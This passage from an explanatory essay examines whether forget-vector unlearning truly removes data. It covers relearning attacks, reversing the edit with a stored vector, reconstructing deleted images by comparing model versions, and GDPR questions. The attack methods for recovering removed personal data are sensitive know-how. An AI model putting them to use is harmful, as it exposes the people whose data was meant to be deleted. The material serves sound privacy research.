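A forget vector could have the same weakness if fine-tuning spreads many small changes over billions of weights. Increasing α would help more of these changes survive rounding, but would also do more damage to retained knowledge. If people will use the rounded model, engineers should measure forgetting on that version.

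Further training can recover removed data when quantisation does not. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, rounding the weights had little effect on performance on the forgotten pictures until about 8 bits, where the networks failed altogether. With further training, the same networks relearned the pictures easily.

Newer methods reduce the problem in language models. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low memorisation of both MUSE forget sets after rounding the weights to 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes training that smooths the loss around the edited model. Perturbing about 0.1 percent of the parameters during this training was enough for a substantial gain.

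### When a whole class returns

To study concept-level requests, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, removed an entire class from a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They then measured how well the network recognised that class after a relearning attack with only five of its pictures. The table shows six of their results, averaged over three runs. Before the attack, accuracy on the forgotten class was below 0.2 percent in every row.

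| Method | Other classes before the attack | Forgotten class after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.00% | 58.70% |
| Boundary Expand | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| SalUn | 98.18% | 95.34% |
| DELETE | 99.98% | 83.84% |
| Gradient ascent | 87.73% | 2.54% |
| Spotter | 99.98% | 0.24% |

The retrained network recovered to 58.7 percent without having trained on the class. Features learned from the other classes are evidently good enough to identify many of its pictures, so only recovery above 58.7 percent suggests leftover data. Six of the nine existing methods that Ha and colleagues tested exceeded that figure. Boundary Expand, which redirects the forgotten class to an extra dummy class, was almost completely reversed.

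Ha and colleagues' own method, Spotter, scatters the internal features of the forgotten pictures so that they no longer form a group. This makes the class much harder to relearn than it is for a network that never saw it, which would overcorrect for a data-level request. Ha and colleagues say that the retrained model is not their standard. They want a removed identity to stay unrecognisable, for instance in a face recognition system.

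The nine methods tested did not include a forget vector. But forgotten classes remained detectable in the features of networks edited with UNMERGE, so data removed by vector subtraction may be recoverable in the same way.

*UNO* (2025) compares edited image generators with retrained ones after brief training on 20 forgotten examples. All the edited models produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Each figure comes from one run with 128 generated images, but the reversal shows why testing on one data set is not enough.

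### A stored vector undoes the edit

Subtraction has a weakness that requires no training at all, because adding the vector back reverses it:

θ_edited + α·v_f = θ_D.

Anyone with the edited model, the vector and the scale can restore the original model exactly. If the edit also added a retain vector, as in Rezaei and colleagues' method, they need that vector and its scale too.

The forget vector contains information about the forget set. In Model State Arithmetic, adding the vector v_f to the clean checkpoint, which may be public, gives the copy that was fine-tuned on the forget set. That copy may reproduce the data more faithfully than the original model because it was trained on the forget set last. A company that keeps the vector therefore keeps a file that consists mostly of the influence it promised to remove.

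To complete a deletion, the company has to delete the forget vector, the fine-tuned copy, the original model and every checkpoint saved after the data entered training. It can keep the clean checkpoint. If the company has already published the original model's weights, it can't recall other people's copies. A company that retrains instead also has to delete its old models and can't recall published copies, but it has no forget vector to delete.

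Keeping old checkpoints for future deletion requests can also conflict with requests already fulfilled. Suppose Anna's records entered training in March and Ben's in June, and Anna asks for deletion first. A checkpoint from May predates Ben's records, so the company could use it for his later request, but it still contains Anna's influence. The company must delete it, remove her influence from it, or measure Ben's vector from a checkpoint before March, which may give a worse result.

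Some methods, including CATA and amnesiac unlearning, depend on keeping such records. Kuo and colleagues store only a single sum of vectors, but anyone who has the sums from before and after a user leaves can subtract one from the other to get that user's vector.

### Comparing the model before and after

An old copy of a model is more revealing beside the new one. If the company edited it by subtraction alone, then

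θ_D − θ_edited = α·v_f.

Comparing the model's weights before and after subtraction yields the forget vector, up to its scale, even if the company has deleted every stored copy of it. Subtraction changes nothing else in the weights, whereas retraining or fine-tuning the whole model also introduces changes unrelated to the forget set. A precise edit may therefore reveal more about the removed data than a less precise one, although this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

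Comparing the original and edited models is realistic. *TRACE* (2026) notes that companies offering machine learning as a service often keep earlier versions for rollback, auditing, debugging or staged release. If a developer publishes both the original and the edited weights, anyone can compare them.

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) reports that access to both the original and the edited model can reveal the features and labels of the deleted data. The leak occurred with both exact and approximate unlearning, so a guarantee about the final model does not prevent it. Two defences, obscuring the parameters and pruning the model, reduced the leakage but made the edited model less useful.

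The extra risk can be large. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) compares reconstructions of deleted images made with and without access to the edited model. The table gives the mean squared error, where a lower value means a closer reconstruction.

| Images | Original model only | Original and edited models |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.208 | 0.064 |
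| CelebA faces | 0.245 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.265 | 0.062 |

Access to both models cut the error by about 70 percent or more on all three sets. *TRACE* extends this kind of attack to text that language models were supposed to have forgotten.

Asking for deletion may make a person's data more exposed. Her records were a tiny part of a huge training set, but the difference between the model before and after deletion reflects them specifically. Handling many requests in one release would mix their vectors and might make each person's data harder to pick out, but the people who asked first would wait longer.

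### What the law might require

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning alone can't make a generative model comply with the law. They too distinguish removal from suppression, and argue that achieving one does not guarantee the other.

Some argue that a method that can't guarantee removal would probably not satisfy a law that requires particular training data to be removed. By that argument, a forget vector would fail too. It is uncertain whether current law requires such removal. Researchers often assume that Article 17 of the GDPR covers trained models as well as the data itself, but Bogen and colleagues describe this as an open question.

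Even perfect removal would not prevent similar outputs. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because the training data includes people's own photographs of the character. A language model retrained without one patient's records may still infer her illness from similar patients' records and details in a user's question. Editing the weights also cannot control how people use the outputs, and even a harmless answer can help someone do harm.

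Bogen and colleagues also warn that it is hard to decide what to remove. Deleting every official image of Spiderman leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while deleting everything about spiders, comics and the colours red and blue removes far too much. Engineers who use forget vectors face the same choice, since they have to select a forget set before computing the vector.

The best reply is that reducing exposure is valuable even without a guarantee. Relearning the data or restoring the original model with a stored vector requires access to the weights, and most people who use a commercial chatbot can only send it questions. If an edit stops the model from giving out a private phone number in reply to ordinary questions, it protects the number's owner from most of the people who might otherwise have seen it. Waiting for a perfect method would leave the number available to everyone.

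Bogen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that reasonable efforts may be enough in some legal contexts, and that perfect guarantees could unduly burden developers. They also cite a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal.

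The reply is convincing when the purpose is to keep information from being seen and the weights stay private. It is much weaker when the weights are published, because anyone can then train the model further. It also fails if the person objects to any use of her data, because hiding the outputs does not end that use. The benefit depends on exposure falling, which the company can't assume if old versions of the model remain available for comparison. A company that relies on a forget vector could honestly say it has reduced the influence of someone's data, but it would need stronger evidence to say the data is gone.
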